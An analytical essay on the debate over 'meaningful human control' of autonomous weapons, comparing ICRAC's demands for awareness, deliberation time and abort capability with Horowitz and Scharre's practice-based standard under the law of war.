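# Meaningful human control over weapons: how much awareness, time to deliberate and power to abort should be required

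## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the phrase "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not only machines, govern the use of force in a substantive way. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for a debate about weapons that pick their own targets. Many governments have since taken it up, but they have not agreed on what a person must know, decide or be able to stop for the control to count as meaningful. States argue about it mainly in a UN forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. International humanitarian law, the law of war, already governs whom and what an army may attack and what care it must take.

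### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, used nearly this wording but noted that states had no agreed definition. In September 2026, a CCW expert group adopted a report by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses that report.

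A person activates an autonomous weapon, but sensor readings then trigger the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets the law of war, describes this process. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle, software or something as simple as a fuse triggers the strike. The user has therefore chosen a kind of target, an area and a period, but not the particular object that will set the weapon off, and usually cannot say exactly when or where that will happen.

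An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC classes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (which circle until their sensors find a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under a person's supervision. Mines aside, the ICRC says autonomous weapons are now used mainly against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that an operator watches almost all of them in real time. It also sees these limits loosening.

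A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because its crew finds the target and releases the weapon from a distance. The British government said of its Reaper drones that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew". By October 2012, those drones had fired 293 Hellfire missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided bombs.

A fire-and-forget missile comes closer to being an autonomous weapon, since it needs no human input after launch and often nobody can call it back. But a person has picked the specific target, and the missile is autonomous only in how it gets there. The ICRC therefore excludes from its definition weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already designated. The difference can be small. A missile that homes in on a particular ship is excluded, but one that searches a stretch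 of sea for any ship of that class is not. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cited the Harpy, a loitering munition, as a weapon already in service that attacks without human approval of the specific target.

The ICRC classes software that only recommends targets as decision support systems, separate from autonomous weapons, because a person still decides on each attack. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the person is really deciding anything. The phrase "meaningful human control" is partly an attempt to address that problem too.

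### The rules of attack

Three rules matter most here, all in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*; the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These gaps matter less because the ICRC regards the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

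Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and to tell them from civilians and civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a hotel used by troops stops qualifying when they leave. Soldiers who surrender, or who are wounded and defenceless, are no longer lawful targets.

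Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage are both judged by what the attacker could foresee beforehand, so the eventual death toll does not determine whether the attack was proportionate. No formula sets the point at which harm becomes excessive.

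Article 57 of the Protocol lists precautions, the practical steps that put the other two rules into practice. It opens with a general duty that, in military operations, "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population". Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this sentence has legal force of its own. "Military operations" is a wider term than "attacks" and includes troop movements and other manoeuvres before anybody fires.

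The next paragraph requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner reads this as a duty of diligence, which a commander can meet and still turn out to be wrong. An army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must use the best means reasonably available to it, and if doubt remains it must find out more before it attacks. Bombing on mere suspicion is a breach. Quéguiner finds American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 hard to reconcile with the rule, because they went ahead on evidence that some senior figure was in a building, without firm knowledge of who it was.

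The same planners must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. In 2003, for example, American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. Planners must also refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. The article requires them to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least.

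Finally, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The rule doesn't specify who must do this. Quéguiner reads it as binding everyone down to the pilot and the tank driver, who cannot use orders as an excuse once they see something the planners missed. He gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, planners began to doubt that a convoy was military only after it had been attacked several times. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in with military ones, and called off further attacks. In the other case, a pilot whose weapon was already on its way to a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. Whether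 the duty to cancel also obliges states to build weapons that can be stopped in this way is a separate and harder question.

Much depends on the meaning of "feasible". The ICRC gives the accepted meaning as "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces, with both military and humanitarian needs counted. What is feasible therefore depends on the equipment available. Quéguiner argues that no state has to buy precision weapons, but that a state which has them must use them when it practically can. He concedes that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the commander. The ICRC applies the argument to autonomous weapons. In its view, if an attacker could have used a different weapon that let a human intervene before the strike, the autonomous weapon's speed does not excuse the lack of intervention, and the law may require the other weapon. On that reading,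 deciding what is feasible already involves comparing weapons, and part of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons deserve a stricter standard is about how to read existing law.

Autonomy also requires people to make these judgements earlier. Since nobody chooses the individual target after activation, the ICRC holds that the user must satisfy the rules in advance for every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that others draw the boundaries of an "attack" differently. It is also unsettled how much of the legal assessment people may leave to the machine. Bruun and colleagues, drawing on states' submissions and a 2022 workshop with 27 legal experts, found wide agreement that the law permits some reliance on autonomous functions, within limits, but no agreement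 on where those limits lie.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British NGO named after the Protocol's rule on the legal review of new weapons, compared this promise with the defence ministry's own 2011 doctrine note. The note described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal", provided the system could be shown to have assessed the legal principles properly.

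The NGO Article 36 published *Killer Robots* in April 2013, on the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. The paper pointed out that a promise of "human control" without further detail rules out almost nothing, because some human will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission. Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

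UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control", but traces the older phrase "human control" to a 2012 US defence directive and a 2010 statement from experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and experts founded to limit military robots and not connected to the ICRC. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and specified that the control should be over each individual attack.

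The phrase caught on quickly. Governments held their first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 countries attended. In a memo for the delegates, the NGO Article 36 (2014) urged states to make control over individual attacks an explicit legal requirement and to explain how people control the weapons already in service. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks, according to the NGO's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. The chair's draft report recorded that many speakers found the notion useful and that others wanted further study.

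The phrase surely appealed to people partly because it was vague. UNIDIR observed that people were already using it without saying whether the control was supposed to be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reported that diplomats still had no binding text in November 2026, when a CCW conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

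### Two premises and three worries

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 made the most careful early attempt to explain the basis for the phrase. Their briefing paper for the CCW's 2016 meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

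The premise about the button is more demanding than the ban on uncontrolled machines, which excludes little because, as Article 36 had itself pointed out, hardly anyone proposes a weapon with no human involvement at all. The button premise also applies beyond autonomous weapons, for example to an officer who approves every suggestion from a targeting program. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who must press a button each time a light bulb comes on, with a weapon firing at every press. Nobody would say that this person controls the weapon, even though they fire it.

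Nearly every weapon in use falls between the light bulb and the soldier with a sword, and the premises do not establish where in that range control becomes meaningful. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a marker for work that states still have to do, and they expect the answer to be political. They do insist that a human has to judge each attack at the tactical level, which they infer from Article 57 because it applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. On their reading, a general's order covering a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not go from one attack to the next on its own.

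Horowitz and Scharre find three worries in the literature that human control is meant to address. The most prominent is accountability. A weapon that meets every legal requirement when it works properly could malfunction and strike the wrong target. Because the operator did not choose that target, it is conceivable that no one would be held responsible. They cite the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Roff and Moyes think this accountability gap narrows considerably if lawyers continue to treat the weapon as a tool, because the law of command responsibility already depends on whether a commander had effective control, and states could add strict liability or dereliction of duty where that law falls short.

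Better liability rules would not settle the question of moral responsibility, because a machine is not a moral agent. Weighing civilian lives against a military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, and some writers hold that a human ought to make it even if a machine could reach the same lawful answer every time.

Controllability is closer to an engineering problem. A weapon that is lawful when it works may still be dangerous when it fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee, and an autonomous weapon could repeat the same error against many targets. Armies do not want weapons they cannot control, but fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to accept more risk.

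A rule can address one of these worries without addressing another. Exhaustive testing, for example, makes a weapon more controllable but does not bring a human conscience into the decision to strike. Proposals for defining the phrase differ accordingly. ICRAC asks for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre start from what soldiers and pilots already do, and ask for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a properly tested weapon with trained operators. A standard based on control over effects requires that people be able to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does, whether or not anyone steers it.

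## The strict standard of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

The most demanding of these proposals dates from the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, where Denise Garcia read out a technical statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control on 14 May 2014. ICRAC (2014) set out "the minimum necessary conditions for meaningful control". The commander or operator needs "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and must be able to notice and respond to any changes since the planning stage. There must be "active cognitive participation in the attack", with enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm could follow. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

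The conditions closely follow the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, though the statement does not cite it. Verifying a target requires awareness, judging proportionality requires deliberation, and cancelling an attack requires a means of stopping it. The main difference is that ICRAC demands "full" awareness regardless of equipment or circumstances, whereas the Protocol requires only what is feasible.

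ICRAC was this strict because it thought software could not make up for whatever the person lacked. It told the delegates that sensors would improve but that nobody had credibly proposed a method for working out whether a target is legitimate. ICRAC held that judgements of proportionality need an experienced commander and "are not reducible to calculation". Many other targeting decisions are subjective too, particularly a justified decision not to fire. War also produces surprises that call for last-minute changes of plan, and testers cannot check a weapon against circumstances nobody has anticipated. An adaptive enemy could trick a machine into firing at the wrong target.

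In its closing statement two days later, ICRAC (2014) urged states to consider a ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons, and proposed basing the ban partly on human control. The three conditions therefore described the kind of control that a ban would protect, not terms for accepting autonomous weapons.

Heather Roff delivered a third statement, on the law, in which ICRAC (2014) argued that command responsibility could not fill the accountability gap. Command responsibility requires effective control, meaning the ability to prevent or punish what subordinates do. ICRAC called such control impossible over a weapon that learns, because its behaviour is probabilistic and therefore unpredictable, and because it is unclear what punishing a weapon would mean. But probabilistic behaviour does not have to be unpredictable. Artillery shells also scatter, and gunners still know roughly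 where they will land. Roff took a more hopeful view two years later, in the briefing paper with Richard Moyes.

### From "must" to "should"

Four years later, Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), restated the conditions for another CCW meeting. Sharkey was ICRAC's chair, and other members had commented on the draft. The three conditions became five. A commander or operator should:

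1. have full awareness of the target area and its context "at the time of initiating a specific attack";
2. notice and respond to changes since the planning stage, for instance if a target is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active cognitive part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the targets, on whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and on its likely incidental and possible accidental effects;
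5. have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

The commander "must have" full awareness in the 2014 wording, but "should have" it in Sharkey's 2018 paper. The softer verb probably reflects the paper's purpose of offering guidelines. Full awareness still seems to be a requirement, since Sharkey put the list under the heading "Necessary conditions" and wrote elsewhere in the paper that there "must" be a means of aborting the attack.

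The phrase about timing relaxes the standard more. The 2014 text didn't specify when full awareness was required, so a literal reader could demand it throughout the attack, which few crews firing at long range could manage. The 2018 version requires the commander to have full awareness when the attack starts. The fifth condition still applies, which limits the benefit of this change. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile might know everything about the target area at launch and still fail the standard, because nobody can call the missile back.

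The new wording still rules out autonomous weapons. It requires a person to be aware of the specific attack and to deliberate on the nature of the target. Someone who activates a weapon to search an area for several hours cannot deliberate on a target that its sensors have not yet found. This is true even if the attack legally begins at activation, as the ICRC believes. The revision also kept the word "full", despite the objection that no army has ever met such a standard.

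### Why targeting needs slow reasoning

Sharkey's argument rests on what people do badly, so progress in AI weakens it less than it weakens ICRAC's 2014 argument, which rested mostly on what machines do badly. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reasoning, which handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, from slow, deliberative reasoning, which people need for tasks such as making a diplomatic decision. Sharkey takes this account from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls the two kinds System 1 and System 2. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it, but deliberation takes attention and memory and is easily disrupted by stress or pressure to decide quickly.

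Automatic reasoning has four habits that make it dangerous in someone who supervises a weapon:

- It suppresses doubt. If something in an ambiguous scene looks like a legitimate target, the observer feels certain that it is one, and no other interpretation comes to mind.
- It invents causes and intentions. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may take them for people loading rifles.
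- It favours what it is told. An operator who relies on it will probably accept a target because a computer suggested it, which is automation bias, and will then pick out the evidence that confirms the choice.
- It ignores missing evidence, and builds a confident story from whatever happens to be in view.

Sharkey illustrates the last habit with a man firing a rifle. An observer who considers only what is in front of them may take him for a hostile fighter. A quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

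This example also helps explain why ICRAC wants awareness, time and an abort capability together. If the wolf is outside the camera's field of view, more time to deliberate will not reveal it. If the wolf is in view but the operator has only a few seconds, the operator may not look for it. And if the operator notices the wolf just after firing, only an abort capability can save the man.

I think this is a strong argument about ambiguous scenes with people in them, where most of the legal difficulty lies. It is weaker for cases like a missile flying towards a ship, where there is little to interpret and a crew that stopped to deliberate might not survive. Sharkey is also more confident than the evidence justifies. The four habits come from general psychology, and the only experiment on a weapons interface that he cites concerns the Tomahawk cruise missile.

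Automation bias does harm only when the computer is wrong. If targeting software came to make far fewer mistakes than the people checking it, an operator who accepted every suggestion might spare more civilians than one who deliberated. ICRAC could still insist that a moral agent must make the decision, but the psychology of error does not support that claim.

### Five levels of control

To apply the psychology to weapons, Sharkey adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery. At level 1, "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack". Sharkey calls this level the ideal and describes it in almost the same words as the five conditions.

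At level 2, a program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack. This "could be acceptable" if the person deliberates about each target, including whether it is permissible to attack. An operator who is distracted or short of time could fail to notice that a target is unlawful. A ranked list is especially risky because people tend to accept whatever comes first.

At level 3, the program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack. Sharkey calls this unacceptable because of automation bias, in which operators come to trust the program's recommendations and stop looking for evidence against them. In the Tomahawk experiment, operators' accuracy fell when the recommendations were wrong.

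The line between levels 2 and 3 looks too sharp to me. A level 3 operator with one suggested target, an hour and good video may well deliberate better than a level 2 operator with forty names and ten minutes. Time and attention are the important things in Sharkey's own reasoning, yet he accepts level 2 conditionally and rejects level 3 outright.

At level 4, the program selects the target and a human has a restricted time to veto the attack. Sharkey expects the time pressure to bring out all four bad habits, and cites the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq as an example. Sharkey also objects that, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, level 4 undermines "well-established presumptions" in the law that protect civilians. One such presumption is that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but an operator who is in doubt and does nothing allows the strike.

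At level 5, the program selects the target and attacks without human involvement. Sharkey rejects this because such a weapon selects targets and applies force autonomously, but that largely repeats the definition of level 5. ICRAC had made the actual arguments in 2014, about what machines cannot judge.

The conditions that describe level 1 can be the minimum even though level 1 is "the ideal". The levels seem to describe how a person and a program divide the work, while the conditions describe what the person must know and be able to do. Someone who chooses from a computer's list could in principle have full awareness, ample time and a way to abort, though Sharkey doubts that people usually will.

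The verdict on level 4 is harder to reconcile with ICRAC's earlier position. In 2014 ICRAC discussed weapons that "Sense and React to Military Objects", such as Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, and Mantis, a German system that shoots down incoming shells. These fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but ICRAC did not count them as fully autonomous. They repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings, with a very low risk to civilians, while someone constantly monitors them and can shut them down. ICRAC thought they "may be acceptable" for defence, though it wanted caution about any wider role. But someone watching such a gun, with seconds to stop it, is at level 4, and Sharkey's paper makes no exception for defensive weapons.

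### If-then rules and agreed exceptions

A year later, ICRAC published a way around this problem in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), a working paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini, two ICRAC members at the universities of Cagliari and Naples. They argue that most definitions fail because they apply one formula to every weapon and every use. Some formulas are too permissive. The Dutch government, for example, located control in the planning stage. That can work for a target that planners already know about and can map, but not for targets of opportunity that a weapon finds later, especially among civilians. Other formulas are too restrictive and would ban weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. This second criticism applies to ICRAC's own 2018 paper, though Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say so.

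They start from three aims of human control, which match the three worries that Horowitz and Scharre had found. Control should act as a fail-safe against malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone legally responsible, and leave the decision to a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the case, so they propose a set of "if-then" rules.

The "if" part of a rule describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Its purpose includes whether it is defensive and whether its targets have people in them. The most important fact about the location is whether civilians are there. How the weapon works matters because some capabilities make it less predictable. The "then" part states the level of control that people must keep, on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. For example, if a weapon only shoots down rockets heading for an inhabited site, then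 level 4 may be enough.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets chosen at the planning stage, or for places without civilians |
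| 4 | A program attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Levels 1 and 2 are the "general default policy", and states may allow less human control only through internationally agreed exceptions for specific types and models of weapon. If states have not considered a new weapon or cannot agree on it, levels 1 and 2 apply, so a government that wants less control has to persuade the others. Loitering, machine learning and swarming always count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

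Level 3 can be enough when people have chosen the target during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. It can also be enough on the high seas or in a desert, if no civilians are present. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the SGR-A1, a robotic sentry on the southern side of the Korean demilitarised zone, as a possible case. Someone must still check whether the people it targets have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

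The refinement fits least well with Sharkey's argument here, because operators are still prone to automation bias in a desert. An operator who has approved a hundred correct suggestions may well approve the next one even if the soldier on the screen has his hands up. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on training to counter the bias but cite no evidence that training works.

They also reworded level 4. Sharkey had described a person with "restricted time to veto", while they describe a supervisor who "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack". The new wording sounds better but gives the supervisor no more time. They acknowledge in a footnote that some defensive weapons may have to react faster than any human can follow. For these they suggest a special regime, with a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

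Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, but a weapon may not be at level 5 if its area and period of operation are so narrow that every targeting decision can be traced reliably to a person. Suppose an operator identifies a particular line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles, which coordinate among themselves so that no two hit the same tank. Strictly speaking, each missile selects its own target, but the operator has chosen the whole line, so they count this as level 1.

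The British Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode it searches a "kill box" that the operator has marked out and hits any valid target it finds there. The missile can't loiter, so an operator would waste it by firing without good reason to think there were targets in the box. Amoroso and Tamburrini still object that the operator's decision isn't linked to the particular vehicle the missile hits, and they would not allow an exception. They point out that an early version, which worked only in this mode, did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that lets a person select the target with a laser. This is good evidence that at least one air force saw a difference between the two modes in that war, but it doesn't show that the first would be unacceptable against an armoured column in open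 country.

The 2019 paper is stricter than the 2018 one about what a weapon must show its user. Amoroso and Tamburrini require it to present its data in a form people can understand and to explain why it is suggesting an action or about to take one. Without this, they argue, an operator cannot have adequate situational awareness. They acknowledge that deep neural networks mostly could not do either in 2019, and conclude that weapons that fail these requirements are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, this would exclude much AI-based target recognition even at level 2, where a human makes the choice.

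They would put all of this into a treaty. Each state would tell the others which weapons it wanted to use with less control and which exception it relied on. It might also have to keep records of each engagement, which a treaty organisation could request if it had good grounds to suspect illegal autonomous operation.

### ICRAC's position since 2024

The conditions have hardly changed. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, ICRAC (2024) again wrote that people who operate autonomous weapons or decide to deploy them "should have" full awareness of the target area, and added that they need enough training to understand the system and its likely actions. ICRAC now requires this awareness "at the time of a specific attack", dropping the word "initiating" from the 2018 wording. If "attack" means the moment when the weapon strikes, the change takes back some of what the 2018 wording conceded.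 ICRAC remarked that the conditions cannot be met for many autonomous weapons.

The treaty that ICRAC wants has changed. In the same submission, it endorsed the ICRC's two-tier approach, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest. The only permissible targets would be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military installations. A building that both civilians and soldiers use would always require human judgement. As Peter Asaro said in ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), regulated weapons "would be permitted to target autonomously" in these limited cases, as long as humans could safely supervise them.

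The 2025 statement departs from ICRAC's earlier positions. In 2014 ICRAC sought a general ban with exceptions for purely defensive systems, and in 2018 its chair rejected levels 4 and 5 outright. A supervised weapon that searches for tanks is at or close to level 4, and the 2025 statement does not limit it to defence.

It isn't clear how the new position fits with the old conditions, and neither text includes an example of a weapon that would satisfy both. Part of the answer may be that a tank is known to be military before the attack, so there is less to deliberate about. But if the tank is parked beside a school, the strike requires a judgement of proportionality. ICRAC insists in the same statement that nobody should automate such judgements, because they concern the value of human lives and any numbers in a program would be arbitrary. The user would therefore still need to know what surrounds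 each tank at the time of the strike, and in most places that means somebody has to be watching.

ICRAC still opposes autonomous weapons that target people. Asaro conceded that lawyers could treat infantry, like tanks, as military objects by nature, but argued that the two differ morally. He reasoned that war aims to reduce the enemy's ability to use force and killing is at most a means to that end, whereas building a machine to target people makes killing them the goal.

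ICRAC (2025) has extended the argument about deliberation to software that only recommends targets. In another submission to the Secretary-General, it argued that producing targets faster and in greater numbers "effectively renders human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless". It also objected to the data behind the target lists, which can sort people into vague categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group. In ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro similarly warned of systems that generate lists faster than people can check whether the targets are lawful. This is Sharkey's worry about level 2 at a much larger scale. A person may still choose every target, but a long list leaves too little of the time for deliberation that made level 2 tolerable.

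In August 2026, ICRAC's home page listed no statement later than May 2025, so these texts appear to be its current position. Asaro has continued to raise the question of review in a personal capacity. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, he told the news agency AFP that both countries had probably used AI to identify targets, and asked how far humans were "actually reviewing the specific targets" (Malay Mail, 2026). He also discussed a strike that Iran said had killed more than 150 people at a school in the city of Minab. Neither the United States nor Israel had confirmed the attack at the time, and Asaro did not know whether AI was involved. But he cited reports that the school had been clearly separate from the neighbouring military site for at least ten years, and asked how old the attackers' data was. If the data was out of date, an operator with plenty of time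 to deliberate could have made the same mistake, unless someone had recently checked the building.

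## The standard drawn from how weapons are used today

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to ICRAC's conditions in July 2014, within two months of their publication. He wrote that it was hard to take them seriously as a minimum when so many weapons that nobody opposes would fail. If states read the conditions strictly, he argued in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult would be banned". He thought it more sensible to start from existing weapons, work out how autonomous ones differ, and explain why that matters.

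Horowitz and Scharre developed this into a full argument in March 2015. They begin by arguing that any usable account of meaningful human control has to fit the weapons that armies now use without controversy, and that ICRAC's account does not. People have attacked places they could not fully observe since at least the catapult. Someone who throws a rock cannot call it back, and commanders have been able to redirect or abort a projectile in flight only with modern weapons. ICRAC had therefore described an ideal that soldiers have seldom or never attained.

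Governments are unlikely to adopt a definition of meaningful human control that outlaws weapons they consider acceptable, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. Such a definition would also do little to explain what autonomy changes. People worry about autonomous weapons because they expect to lose a kind of control they have now. If a man with a sling also lacks meaningful control under the definition, then showing that an autonomous weapon lacks it does not identify what would be lost.

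The point about autonomy is stronger than the one about adoption, because a standard can be right even if governments refuse it. But the autonomy point does not count equally against all of ICRAC's demands. Almost no one attacking from a distance can have full awareness, and a bullet or shell cannot be recalled. But someone often does have time to deliberate, even if it is not the person who fires. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide, and a soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second, but Horowitz and Scharre also describe strikes on fixed targets that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have examined beforehand.

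Accepted practice also changes. Scharre wrote in 2014 that many next-generation munitions would carry a communications link so that operators could redirect them in flight, and that the newest version of the Harpy left the choice of target to a person. Armies have their own reasons to want this control, since it helps them waste fewer expensive missiles and hit fewer of their own troops. If practice sets the standard, the standard ought to rise as recallable weapons become normal. The 2015 paper does not address this. It concludes that demands for an abort capability "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier remark about modern weapons.

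### The light bulb and the fighter pilot

The paper illustrates control that is not meaningful with a person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on, an example that Horowitz and Scharre credit to Peter Asaro. That person causes every shot but knows nothing about what the weapon will hit or why.

A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range looks uncomfortably similar. The pilot knows about the enemy plane only through sensors and processors, may have only seconds to decide, and fires a missile that a computer steers. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless hold that the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate. They want a definition that separates the two cases.

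On this account, people can depend on machines for all their information about a target and still be in control. But the two people differ in what they are thinking, which is hard to check. An inspector would see each of them receive a signal and press a button. A tired pilot who has come to trust the display could slip from one case into the other without anyone, including the pilot, noticing.

The paper surveys infantry clearing a building, air-to-air combat, air strikes on planned and unplanned targets, missiles and torpedoes fired at sea, and the supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles and bases. Horowitz and Scharre find the same three components of meaningful human control in all of them:

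1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

This standard relies on design, testing and training to provide the control that ICRAC seeks through the ability to abort. A fire-and-forget missile meets the standard because trained operators know its limits and how it behaves in a given setting, and can use that knowledge to decide when to fire it. Not everyone involved needs to know everything about the attack. If one officer chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is responsible for their own part. They may rely on each other, but not with "blind trust".

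None of the components mentions who selects the target, which is odd because Scharre had treated that question as central in 2014. He called a weapon semi-autonomous if a human selects the specific target or group of targets, autonomous if the machine does, and fully autonomous if the human is also unaware of the selection or unable to intervene. He counted only two fully autonomous weapons in existence at the time, the Harpy and a torpedo mine called the PMK-2. Under the 2015 components, however, an operator can be in control without choosing any particular target. Crews of supervised defensive systems do this when they set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and stand ready to switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre had criticised ICRAC for missing what is new about autonomy, but their own test also leaves it out.

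How strict the standard is depends on what "the target" means in the second component. If it means the particular object the weapon will strike, a searching weapon fails, because nobody who launches one has information about that object, and the standard comes close to ICRAC's. If it means a type of object, such as enemy radars, a well-tested searching weapon can pass. The defensive systems on the list could pass only under this looser meaning, so it is presumably the intended one.

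The looser meaning still rules some things out. In the 1980s the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew beyond the horizon and searched for Soviet ships. It went out of service in the 1990s, and Scharre reports naval officers' explanation that nobody had properly understood how to use it. Their ships had no good way of locating the Soviet fleet, so they did not know where to fire. An officer who knew so little about a stretch of sea could hardly have judged whether merchant ships were in it.

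### Whether "enough information" settles anything

Horowitz and Scharre reject ICRAC's "full" information in favour of "adequate", the word used by the NGO Article 36. Information is adequate if it allows the person to make "an informed decision about the lawfulness of their action". But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander who asks how much information is enough must therefore work out what "feasible" means, and that word is just as open to argument as "adequate".

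Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that the NGO's information requirement adds nothing because the law of war already requires such information. The same objection can be made to the second component.

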